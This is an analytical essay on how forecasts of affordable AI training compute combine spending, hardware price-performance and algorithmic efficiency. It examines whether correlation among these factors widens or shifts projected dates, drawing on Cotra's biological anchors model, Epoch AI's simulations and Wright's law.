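# Correlation among hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending in forecasts of affordable AI compute

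## What is affordable training compute, and what do forecasts assume about its three factors?

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are individual additions and multiplications. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. Larger runs have tended to produce better models in a fairly regular way, so forecasters use compute to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. They estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system (the compute requirement), and then the year in which somebody could afford that much.

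Affordable compute is the most computation, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, that the best-funded developer could buy for one training run in a given year. Forecasters usually estimate it from three factors. Spending is how many dollars the developer is willing and able to spend on compute for that run. Price-performance is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when less computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and its growth is called algorithmic progress.

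Forecasters usually estimate each factor from its own historical trend and multiply the results. They assume, often without stating it, that the factors are independent, meaning that knowing how fast one grows would not help predict how fast the other two grow. There are fairly obvious reasons to doubt this. Money pays for chip factories and researchers' experiments, and better algorithms make products that attract more money. If the three factors tend to speed up and slow down together, then fast growth in all three and a stall in all three are both more likely than the usual forecasts imply.

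### From dollars to a date

Write S for spending in year t, H for price-performance, and A for algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year in which A equals 1. Affordable compute C is then

C(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t)

The product of S and H is physical compute, the number of operations the chips execute. Multiplying by A gives effective compute, the number of operations needed to get the same result with base-year algorithms. With $100 million and hardware that delivers 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a developer gets 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since the base year, that equals 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

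Dollars and operations need to be counted separately because the number of operations a dollar buys keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* notes that computation has become exponentially cheaper, so the number of operations in a training run is a poor guide to what its developer was willing to pay. It adds that over the preceding decade, spending on compute for machine learning grew much faster than hardware improved.

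Multiplying the three factors together is a simplification. Pilz and colleagues instead use functions, in which hardware turns an investment of i dollars into a compute budget b = f_h(i) and algorithms turn that budget into performance p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Reducing this to a product of three numbers assumes that twice the money buys twice the computation and that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of computation in small and large training runs. Either assumption could be false. Hardware and algorithmic progress also overlap. Much of the recent gain in AI chips came from a switch to number formats with fewer digits, which Pilz and colleagues give as an example of an advance that needs both hardware and software. Forecasters have to count this gain under one factor or the other, and most count it under hardware.

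Exponential growth is easier to handle in logarithms, where a product becomes a sum:

log C(t) = log S(t) + log H(t) + log A(t)

Growth rates therefore add. The convenient unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, so that growth of 1 OOM a year is tenfold growth a year. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 0.30/T OOM a year. Call the three growth rates g_S, g_H and g_A, and suppose that they stay constant. If R is the compute requirement, in base-year algorithms, and C₀ is what a developer can afford in the starting year t₀, then affordable compute crosses the requirement in the year

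t* = t₀ + (log R − log C₀) / (g_S + g_H + g_A)

For a given gap in compute, the date it closes depends only on the sum of the growth rates. A gap of 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) closes in 15 years at a combined rate of 0.4 OOM a year, and in 12 years at 0.5. The uncertainty in that sum, and so in the date, depends on the uncertainty in each rate and on their correlation, meaning whether high values of one tend to come with high values of the others.

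Some forecasters apply algorithmic progress to the compute requirement, which then shrinks every year, instead of to physical compute. This doesn't change the result, because dividing R by A gives the same crossing point as multiplying physical compute by A.

### Cotra's biological anchors model

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report circulated in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the report's headline timeline, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible. This section focuses on the report's structure, which later forecasters kept.

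Cotra spent most of her effort on estimating the compute requirement. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation "trained" it, a question with several defensible answers. The following figures come from a visual summary of her report published in 2022 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. An anchor's horizon is how much data, measured in seconds of human-speed experience, it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

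| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 65% for the three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | |
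| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than every anchor implies | | 10% |

The mixture is enormously wide. It gives non-negligible probability to requirements anywhere from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

Cotra compared this distribution with three forecasts of affordability. For hardware, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after six orders of magnitude of progress. This rate is a compromise between Moore's law, under which computation per dollar doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, and the slower doubling every three to four years that she found for 2008 to 2018.

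Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the pages of Cotra's report that explain her spending forecast. Cotra started from a $1 billion training run in 2025. She noted that the largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and had market values about ten times as large, and she thought a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a project that promised transformative AI. A project of hundreds of billions of dollars was therefore conceivable by 2040. Since a whole project costs perhaps two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, she put the final run at $100 billion. A hundredfold rise in 15 years is a doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounds to about two. (Hadshar's own comparison lists 2.5.) After 2040, growth slows until spending reaches a ceiling of 1 percent of the GDP of the largest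 national economy, a figure Cotra based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Spending can then grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3 percent a year.

Cotra's spending forecast depends partly on the other two factors. She expected the big AI companies to grow as a share of the economy, and so to borrow more, "in the worlds where AI progress continues", and that progress would have to come from hardware and algorithms. The spreadsheet leaves out this condition, so spending rises on schedule even if a user sets hardware and algorithms to improve very slowly.

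For algorithms, Cotra relied on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built yet. She also set the rate separately for each anchor, arguing that if the lifetime anchor is right, the compute requirement is already low and there is less room to reduce it. The model therefore deliberately links algorithmic progress to the compute requirement, but does not link it to spending or hardware.

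In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim describes the model's three affordability components as multiplicative, each following a logistic curve that grows roughly exponentially and then flattens as it nears a limit. Before any of the curves flattens, the growth rates are about 0.12 OOM a year for hardware, 0.15 for spending and 0.09 to 0.15 for algorithms. Together they add up to around 0.4 OOM a year, or a factor of about 2.5.

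The final step is simple. For every year, Cotra computes what a developer can afford and reads off how much of the requirement distribution lies below it. In symbols, leaving aside her corrections for very low requirements,

P(affordable by year t) = Σ w_k × F_k( log S(t) + log H(t) + log A_k(t) )

where w_k is the weight of anchor k, F_k its cumulative distribution over the logarithm of the requirement, and A_k the algorithmic efficiency that goes with it. The output is about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

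### The objection to single numbers

In that formula S, H and A_k are fixed paths, with one value per year, and only F_k has any spread. This was Matthew Barnett's main complaint in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. The inputs for prices, algorithms and spending are point estimates, or single numbers, so the distribution over dates does not reflect a user's uncertainty about them. He also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic, with about an 80 percent chance that its milestones would come late, and concluded that a corrected distribution would be wider and later. Barnett acknowledged that Cotra had made very modest claims about these inputs. She called them tentative, ran a sensitivity analysis and invited readers to enter their own numbers. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

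Marius Hobbhahn raised the same objection when he reworked the model with faster algorithmic progress, which brought his best-guess median forward to 2036. He wrote that the halving times for prices and for algorithms were static numbers, and that ideally they would be distributions that change over time. The model didn't support such distributions, so he widened his personal forecast by hand afterwards.

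Barnett and Hobbhahn were concerned with missing uncertainty, but leaving out uncertainty also rules out correlation, because a constant cannot vary together with anything. A reader who believes that fast spending growth and fast algorithmic progress go together can represent that belief in Cotra's calculation only by running two or three scenarios and deciding how likely each one is.

The omission perhaps has little effect on the width of Cotra's own result, because her uncertainty about the compute requirement is much larger. An error of 0.1 OOM a year in the combined growth rate adds up to 2.5 OOM over 25 years, while the medians of her lowest and highest anchors lie 13 OOM apart. For a forecaster with a narrower view of the requirement, the omission is serious. It also affects the probability of early dates. A commenter under Barnett's post observed that extra uncertainty thickens both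 tails, so taking the criticism seriously should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030, even though Barnett came to expect later dates.

The three inputs do strongly affect where the forecast is centred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts predicted, among other things, hardware prices, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of image classifiers. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model without changing her requirement distribution, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The largest single reason was slower growth in spending, which the superforecasters' predictions implied would double every 8.4 years.

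Hadshar then tried to put an interval around this result. The "most aggressive" case combines the 5th percentile for hardware prices with the 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic efficiency, and gives a median date of about 2065. The "most conservative" case combines the opposite extremes and gives a date after 2100. Hadshar treats the pair as equivalent to a 90 percent confidence interval, which is right only if the three inputs are perfectly correlated. Setting all three to their extremes at once builds in this correlation, but Hadshar does not present it as an assumption. If the inputs were independent, the chance of all three landing in their most favourable 5 percent at once would be 1 in 8,000, and the interval would be far wider than a 90 percent interval.

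### Separate draws: the Direct Approach interactive model

The standard way to avoid relying on point estimates is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and collects the results into a distribution. Epoch AI did this in 2023 with an interactive model built on its Direct Approach, a framework that Barnett had helped write. The compute requirement comes from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a language model's prediction error to its size and training data. Epoch AI uses this law to estimate how much compute it would take before a human judge needed thousands of words or more to tell the model's scientific writing from an expert's. The framework yields something like an upper bound, so Epoch AI shifts the distribution towards lower values.

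An appendix gives the simulation line by line. At the start of each run, the program draws

- a growth rate for spending, r_S, from a normal distribution;
- a growth rate for the world economy, and a maximum share of world output that one training run could absorb;
- a rate of algorithmic progress, R_a, from a normal distribution, and a multiplier T_a for how well progress in image recognition carries over to potentially transformative systems;
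- a limit on total algorithmic improvement;
- a yearly gain h from chips that specialise in AI work.

Spending then compounds at r_S, and algorithmic efficiency at T_a × R_a, until each nears its limit. Hardware follows a projection of the speed of top graphics processors, which the appendix takes as given, plus the gain h, capped at 250-fold. (The printed formula takes the larger of the two values, but a cap requires the smaller.) In each run, transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year in which the product of algorithmic efficiency, investment and FLOP per dollar exceeds the requirement. The forecast probability for a given year is the share of runs in which this has happened by then. Epoch AI reports 57 percent by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, with a median of 2029, and warns that these figures illustrate what extrapolation implies and are not its all-things-considered view.

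Anyone who quotes the inputs has to say which ones. The ranges in the main text and the distributions in the appendix do not agree:

| Growth rate, 80% interval | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 146% to 246% a year | 34% to 91% a year (mean 62.7, standard deviation 22.3) |
| Algorithmic efficiency, before the transfer multiplier | 0.244 to 0.775 OOM a year | 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year (mean 0.550, standard deviation 0.156) |

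According to the log of updates, Epoch AI replaced its defaults for algorithms in July 2023 and for spending in October 2023. The appendix figures match the old defaults, which explains the mismatch with the text. Before any ceiling is applied, spending grows about 11-fold in five years at the appendix's mean rate and about 230-fold at the middle of the range in the text. The newer range also looks high compared with the historical growth of 26 to 151 percent a year that Epoch AI cites just above it. The appendix is still the right place to see how the simulation works, but its numbers are not the final ones.

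The program draws r_S, R_a and h independently, so a run in which spending grows at 90 percent a year is no more likely than any other to have fast algorithmic progress. It draws each rate once and holds it for the whole run, up to the limits, so a run that starts with fast algorithmic progress also has it in every later year. Separate draws answer Barnett's objection because the result now reflects uncertainty. They also set the correlation between factors to zero, whereas the previous model could not represent correlation at all.

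Once spending reaches its ceiling as a share of world output, it grows only as fast as the economy, while algorithms keep improving at their old rate towards a separate limit. This assumption is doubtful unless algorithmic progress is independent of spending on compute. Epoch AI contrasts its extrapolations with models in which investment determines the growth rates, and suggests that extrapolation can overstate the likelihood of especially long timelines.

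### Current practice

Forecasts of affordable compute still normally multiply three separate trends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond the human level, assumes that hardware improves 1.5× a year, investment in compute grows 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, this is more than twice as fast as Cotra's combined rate. The investment figure covers the industry's hardware purchases, not the budget of one training run, but the report notes that the largest runs have grown at about the same rate as hardware and investment combined, roughly 4× a year.

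Genewein and colleagues write that each rate could be off and that, because the errors compound, the overall rate could be significantly larger or smaller. They cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as 6× a year, which alone would double the overall rate. But they do not say in the footnote with the arithmetic how the errors compound. Errors in the same direction add up in full, but if the errors are unrelated, a high rate will often offset a low one, which makes the overall rate less uncertain.

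### Three meanings of "not independent"

People who say the three factors are not independent can mean different things, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

Correlated uncertainty in the growth rates bears directly on a Monte Carlo forecast. Suppose a forecaster does not know whether algorithmic efficiency will grow 3× or 6× a year over the next decade, and then learns that spending grew much faster than expected. If that news makes 6× look more likely, the two rates are correlated in the forecaster's beliefs, and drawing them separately misrepresents those beliefs. Formally, the growth rates g_S, g_H and g_A are independent only if their joint distribution is the product of their three separate distributions. A shared cause can make them dependent even if no factor affects another. For example, a recession would slow hardware improvement and hold down spending.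 The XPT superforecasters gave global economic decline as a reason hardware might improve slowly, and belt-tightening at the big technology companies as a reason spending might disappoint.

Correlation is distinct from causation, in which the level or growth of one factor helps produce the growth of another. Barnett hints at causation when he says that a pessimist about hardware should be similarly conservative about whatever depends on it, potentially including algorithmic progress. Another commenter under his post suggested that rising investment may be partly responsible for the fall in chip prices, since the cost of a leading chip factory has doubled about every four years. Causal effects can also oppose each other. Some XPT forecasters expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold down training budgets, while others expected more capable AI to earn more money and push budgets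 up. If both effects are similarly strong, spending may barely correlate with efficiency even though efficiency strongly affects it.

A trend in algorithmic progress measured over a decade of booming investment already includes any boost from that investment. A forecast that assumes the boom will end but keeps the same rate of algorithmic progress will therefore be too high if investment contributed to that progress. The difference between causation and correlation also matters for policy. If a government caps the size of training runs, a causal link from compute to algorithms implies slower algorithmic progress, whereas a correlation that arose only because investors' optimism drove both gives no reason to expect a slowdown.

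Finally, people sometimes mean only that the historical curves rise together. They do, but this is very weak evidence for either of the other claims. If two quantities grow at perfectly steady rates, say 1.5× and 3× a year, their logarithms both follow straight lines over time, so the correlation between those logarithms is exactly 1. The same is true for any other pair of steady growth rates, so the coefficient shows only that both quantities rose. A forecaster needs to know whether the factors tended to run ahead of their trends at the same time, and curves this smooth contain almost no information about that.

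## How far would correlated growth move the projected date?

If the three growth rates tend to be high or low together, the range of plausible dates widens, and the late end moves further than the early end. The median date does not move in the simplest version of the calculation. How much the widening matters depends mostly on whether fast growth lasts and how well the forecaster knows the compute requirement.

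### The variance of total growth

Write g for the total growth rate, g_S + g_H + g_A. Suppose a forecaster gives each rate a mean and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far from the mean the rate might typically turn out to be. The mean of g is the sum of the three means, whatever the correlations. The spread takes another step. Let d_S, d_H and d_A be the amounts by which the true rates differ from their means. Squaring the total deviation gives three squares and three cross products:

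(d_S + d_H + d_A)² = d_S² + d_H² + d_A² + 2d_S·d_H + 2d_S·d_A + 2d_H·d_A

Averaging over everything the forecaster thinks possible turns each square into a variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The average of a cross product such as d_S·d_A equals ρ_SA·σ_S·σ_A, where ρ_SA is the correlation coefficient of the pair, a number between −1 and 1. So

Var(g) = σ_S² + σ_H² + σ_A² + 2ρ_SH·σ_S·σ_H + 2ρ_SA·σ_S·σ_A + 2ρ_HA·σ_H·σ_A

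With independent rates, the last three terms are zero. With perfect correlation, the right-hand side becomes (σ_S + σ_H + σ_A)², so the standard deviations add, giving the largest spread that any set of correlations can produce. Each pair's correlation is weighted by the product of the two standard deviations, so even a strong correlation between two precisely known rates barely changes the spread.

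Negative correlations make the total less uncertain, and a forecaster can introduce one by deriving one input from another. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which compares models trained on a constant $1,000 budget with those of the largest spenders, divides fivefold yearly growth in training compute by hardware growth of 1.4× to get investment growth of 3.57×. If hardware improves faster than 1.4×, investment must have grown more slowly by the same factor, and the two errors cancel exactly in physical compute. Giving the two rates independent error bars therefore adds uncertainty that the original measurement did not have.

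### An illustrative example

The standard deviations in the following example are round numbers that serve to show the arithmetic, and nobody should read them as estimates.

| Growth rate | Mean ± standard deviation, OOM a year | Middle 80% as yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 1.9× to 3.4× |
| Price-performance | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 1.2× to 1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.48 ± 0.20 | 1.7× to 5.4× |

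The means are close to published figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts growth in price-performance at about 1.3× a year and in algorithmic efficiency at about 3×, or 0.11 and 0.48 OOM. The spending figure matches the 2.5× that Genewein and colleagues use for investment. They think Moore's law is perhaps the least uncertain factor, so the example gives hardware the smallest spread. The three means add up to 1.00 OOM, or tenfold growth a year.

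Let D be the gap in compute, here 6 OOM. With steady growth it closes after

T = D / g

years. Faster growth always means an earlier crossing, so the chance of crossing within t years is the chance that g is at least D/t. If the rates are jointly normal, g is normal too, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Ten percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and ten percent lies that far below it. The 10–90% range for T therefore runs from D/(μ + 1.28σ) to D/(μ − 1.28σ).

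| Correlation | Standard deviation of g | 10–90% range of T, years | Chance of T under 4 years | Chance of T over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and algorithms at −0.5, others 0 | 0.18 | 4.9 to 7.8 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| None | 0.23 | 4.6 to 8.5 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Spending and algorithms at 0.5, others 0 | 0.27 | 4.5 to 9.1 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| Every pair at 0.5 | 0.29 | 4.4 to 9.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
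| Perfect | 0.34 | 4.2 to 10.6 | 7.1% | 12.0% |

The median is 6 years in every row. A normal distribution is symmetric, so half of it lies above its mean however wide it is, and the mean growth rate of 1.00 closes the gap in 6 years.

Perfect correlation brings the early end of the 10–90% range forward by only about half a year, but it has a larger effect on the probabilities of more extreme dates. Compared with independence, it makes a crossing within four years about five times as likely and a wait of more than ten years about three times as likely. Correlation therefore matters more to someone who has to prepare for unlikely early dates than to someone who wants a central range.

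Most of the effect comes from the correlation between spending and algorithms, which have the two largest standard deviations. The product of those deviations accounts for five eighths of everything the correlations can add. Correlating only price-performance and algorithms at 0.5 gives a range of 4.6 to 8.7 years, and correlating only spending and price-performance gives 4.6 to 8.6, which is barely distinguishable from the range under independence. So, at least with these inputs, evidence about whether spending and algorithmic progress are correlated is much more useful than evidence about how either correlates with hardware price-performance.

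Hardware may matter even less than the example implies. In the Direct Approach model, Epoch AI assumes that developers replace chips after about 3 years if chips get 30 percent faster each year, but after 12 years if chips stop improving. A chip used four times as long delivers four times as many operations for its price, a gain of 0.6 OOM. Six years without hardware progress would mean losing about 0.7 OOM compared with 30 percent a year. On these assumptions, the one-time gain from longer service life makes up for most of a six-year stall.

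Correlation widens the range less here than it would if the three rates were equally uncertain, because algorithmic efficiency alone accounts for 78 percent of the variance under independence. Going from independence to perfect correlation multiplies the standard deviation by 1.5, whereas equal uncertainty would give a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

The size of the algorithmic spread is disputed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate of 1.27 a year in natural logarithms, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 3.61. This equals 0.55 OOM a year, with an interval from 0.29 to 1.57. A normal distribution of the same width would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, compared with 0.20 in the example. With 0.33 and independent rates, the example gives a range of 4.2 to 10.8 years, slightly wider than the range with 0.20 and perfect correlation. Using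 too narrow a range for algorithms is therefore probably a larger source of error than ignoring correlation.

The projected date also depends on the assumed mean growth rates. The rates in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, including 2.8× a year for algorithms, multiply to 14× a year rather than 10×, or 1.15 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate the gap closes in 5.2 years. The faster rate shifts the whole distribution, including the median, by an amount that correlation alone produces only in the late tail.

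### Why the late end moves further

The asymmetry comes from dividing the distance by the growth rate, g. Under independence, the 10th and 90th percentiles of growth lie 0.29 OOM a year below and above the mean. The faster rate makes the date 1.4 years earlier, and the slower rate makes it 2.5 years later. Under perfect correlation, the percentiles lie 0.44 OOM a year from the mean, and the date becomes 1.8 years earlier or 4.6 years later. Each further reduction in growth adds a longer delay than the last, while further increases bring the date forward by less each time and never by more than the 6 years available in total.

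That lopsidedness affects the mean date even though the median stays put. For modest spreads the mean is roughly

E(T) ≈ (D/μ) × (1 + σ²/μ²)

which gives 6.3 years under independence, 6.5 with every pair at 0.5 and 6.7 with perfect correlation. These figures are somewhat too low, because the approximation leaves out the most extreme runs. Strictly speaking the mean does not exist in this example. A normal distribution gives some probability to growth at or near zero, where the crossing time is infinite or nearly so. Under perfect correlation about one run in 600 has no growth or negative growth, against about one in 190,000 under independence. The average from a simulation would then depend on what the programmer did with those few runs.

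Published forecasts show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* accompanies a more elaborate model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, for which Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its *Monte Carlo analysis* table puts the median arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2043. The 10th percentile is 2029, 14 years earlier, while the 90th is 2100 or later, at least 57 years after the median. This long tail pulls the mean to 2051, eight years past the median. Slow growth is only one reason for the tail, since Davidson's model also draws the compute requirement at random.

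The median is safer for a forecaster who has to report one number. *How predictable is technological progress* (2015), a statistical study of the costs of 66 technologies, forecasts median costs for much the same reason. When the rate of improvement is uncertain, the expected cost grows without bound as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster can also calculate the median without knowing the variance.

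The fixed median depends on the symmetry of the normal distribution. If growth rates can be high but not negative, a skewed distribution such as the log-normal is more natural, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses one for a growth rate in its simulation. Giving all three rates in the example log-normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations puts the median at about 6.2 years under independence and 6.3 under perfect correlation. Correlation therefore moves the date later, where one might expect a boom to bring it forward, but the shift is too small to matter.

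### Yearly shocks and lasting differences in rate

So far each growth rate has been uncertain but constant over time, as in the Direct Approach simulation. Growth could also vary from year to year around a known average. For example, a chip shortage might slow growth one year and more investment might speed it up the next. These two kinds of uncertainty accumulate very differently over time, and so do the effects of correlation within each.

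Suppose that total growth in each year differs from its average by a fresh random shock with standard deviation K, unrelated to the shocks before it. After t years the variances of the shocks have added up to K²t. A lasting error in the growth rate, with standard deviation σ, repeats itself every year. It shifts the logarithm of affordable compute by t times the error, so its variance is σ²t². If both are present and unrelated,

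Var(log C after t years) = K²t + σ²t²

and each of K² and σ² is a sum with its own three correlation terms, like the one for Var(g) above.

If K and σ both equal 0.23 OOM, the example's figure for the independent case, then after six years yearly shocks leave affordable compute uncertain by 0.56 OOM and a lasting error leaves it uncertain by 1.36 OOM. Perfect correlation raises these to 0.83 and 2.04 OOM. At average growth of 1 OOM a year, an error of 1 OOM shifts the crossing by about a year, so perfect correlation adds roughly a quarter of a year to the standard deviation of the date for yearly shocks and about two thirds of a year for lasting errors. Bad years that hit all three factors at once therefore move the date less than a shared cause that keeps all three slow for a decade.

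The technology study builds its forecasts from the same two parts. In its basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecaster estimates the drift from m past years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) gives the expected squared error of a forecast t years ahead as

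K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The terms are equal when t = m, that is, when the forecast covers as many years as the data. With ten years of data and a six-year forecast, the terms are 6 and 3.6, so the shocks contribute more.

The example gives lasting differences in rate more weight than the formula does, because the formula assumes that the past drift continues forever and only has to be measured. For transistors, one of the longest records in the study with 38 observations, the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.10 OOM. Averaging over that many years pins the drift down to within about 0.02 OOM a year. The example's 0.04 for price-performance is more than twice as large because it allows for the possibility that the next ten years will differ from the last ten. People who forecast AI spending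 have an even better reason to add such a margin, since nobody has data on what happens when training budgets reach a noticeable share of a company's value. These doubts about lasting rates tend to involve several factors at once.

In an intermediate case, part of each year's shock carries over to the following year. The technology study found good evidence that a fast year tends to precede another fast year, and extended its model to include this carry-over. The carry-over it estimates for transistors raises the variance from shocks after six years by about 30 percent. But the variance still grows roughly in proportion to t in the long run, so a one-year carry-over adds much less long-run variance than a permanent change in rate would.

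### Uncertainty about the compute requirement

The analysis above treats the gap of 6 OOM as known, and sometimes it nearly is. For example, a government that plans to monitor training runs may want to know when developers will be able to afford a particular level of effective compute, so that it can decide how far its monitoring should reach in five years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that such a regime will have to cover more and more compute as hardware and algorithms improve. Correlation has its full effect on forecasts of when developers will be able to afford a particular level.

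Forecasts of transformative AI are in a different position, since their authors disagree about the requirement by many orders of magnitude. When the gap and the growth rate are unrelated and their relative errors are small, those relative errors combine as

(σ_T / T)² ≈ (σ_D / D)² + (σ_g / μ)²

This is a first-order approximation, which replaces the curve 1/g with a straight line near the mean. If the gap is known, the relative spread of T is 0.23 under independence and 0.34 under perfect correlation. If the gap is instead 6 ± 3 OOM, the relative spread becomes √(0.25 + 0.052), or 0.55, under independence and √(0.25 + 0.116), or 0.60, under perfect correlation. Perfect correlation, the most extreme assumption, then increases the spread by only a tenth, compared with a half when the gap is known. An error of 3 OOM strains the approximation, because about 2 percent of draws would put the requirement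 below what a developer can already afford, but the comparison should hold well enough.

When the standard deviation of the gap is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, uncertainty about the requirement adds as much variance as moving from independent to perfectly correlated growth rates. Cotra's anchors are far more uncertain than this, so correlation among her growth rates would barely matter.

Cotra's conclusions could change more if someone correlated the growth rates with the requirement. She did this to some extent when she assumed less room for algorithmic progress under the lifetime anchor, where the requirement is lowest. If larger gaps tend to go with faster growth, very early and very late dates both become less likely. A correlation r between the gap and total growth subtracts 2r(σ_D/D)(σ_g/μ) from the right-hand side of the formula. With r = 0.5 and independent growth rates, the relative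 spread falls from 0.55 to 0.43. Perfect correlation among the three growth rates would increase the spread, but by a smaller amount. Modellers who worry about independence among the growth rates should perhaps look first at the correlation between growth and the requirement.

### When the median moves

Most models cap at least one factor, and correlation can then shift the median as well. Suppose that algorithms in the example can gain at most 3 OOM in total and the gap is again exactly 6 OOM. The cap makes no difference in the average run, because algorithms have gained only 2.9 OOM by year 6. In a run with faster algorithmic progress, algorithms may reach the cap early, and spending and price-performance then have to supply the other 3 OOM at their own pace. The crossing time is the larger of 6/g and 3/(g_S + g_H).

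If the rates are perfectly correlated, runs with fast algorithmic progress also have fast spending growth and fast hardware progress, and the median stays at 6 years. If the rates are independent, many runs combine fast algorithmic progress with slow spending growth. In those runs, the ceiling stops the extra algorithmic progress from making up for the lower spending, so the median rises to about 6.5 years. Correlation brings the median date forward by half a year in this example, as much as it moved the early end of the range in the original example.

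A ceiling on spending need not have the same effect. If spending can grow only a hundredfold, or 2 OOM, it reaches that limit in about five years, and the remaining growth has to come from price-performance and algorithms. The median moves to about 6.8 years under independence and 6.7 under perfect correlation. The ceiling delays the date by far more than any correlation can bring it forward. Spending has usually stopped growing after year 5, so its earlier correlation with algorithmic growth has little effect on the date.

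Causal links can move the median for a separate reason: they change average growth as well as its spread. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. If so, a slowdown in compute also lowers the expected rate of algorithmic progress.

The Direct Approach model's ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress are low enough to affect the projected date. Epoch AI caps spending on one training run at 0.0137 to 1.46 percent of world output (an 80 percent interval). With 2023 output of $117 trillion, that is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, or 2.4 to 4.4 OOM above the $61 million Epoch AI assumed for the largest run in 2023. Total algorithmic gains have a median limit of about 5 OOM. Growth also slows well before the limit: when the uncapped trend for either factor reaches its ceiling, the model allows only 63 percent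 of the ceiling. Once a simulation reaches both ceilings without meeting its compute requirement, further progress comes only from better hardware and growth in the world economy, which at about 1.9 percent a year adds 0.008 OOM annually. Such simulations help explain why the model's 10th percentile is 2025 and its median 2029, while its 90th percentile is 2084.

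## Does higher spending make computation cheaper or more expensive?

Higher spending on chips probably makes computation more expensive for the first year or two and cheaper later. Factories can't produce much more than planned at short notice, so buyers with more money bid up prices. Over several years, manufacturers add capacity, gain experience and pay for research, and their costs fall. The correlation between spending and price-performance therefore depends on the length of the forecast.

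Industry-wide spending is the relevant measure, because manufacturers learn from every chip they make, whoever buys it. Spending on the largest training run can grow at a very different rate. *Trends in AI* (2026), an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year. But Epoch AI's chip sales estimates imply that all buyers together spent only about 63 percent more on AI chips in 2025 than in 2024.

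### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building a given aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time a plant's cumulative output doubled. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is

cost ∝ (cumulative output)^−w

where w is the learning exponent. Wright's figure for aircraft, a 20 percent fall per doubling, corresponds to a w of 0.32.

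This pattern could arise because workers and managers get better at running the process, or because a larger plant spreads its fixed costs over more units. Firms that expect to sell more also have more reason to invest in research. In the chemical industry, Sinclair and colleagues found that output and cost were most closely connected for products that had their own research projects on the production process. So cumulative output may partly be a proxy for research spending.

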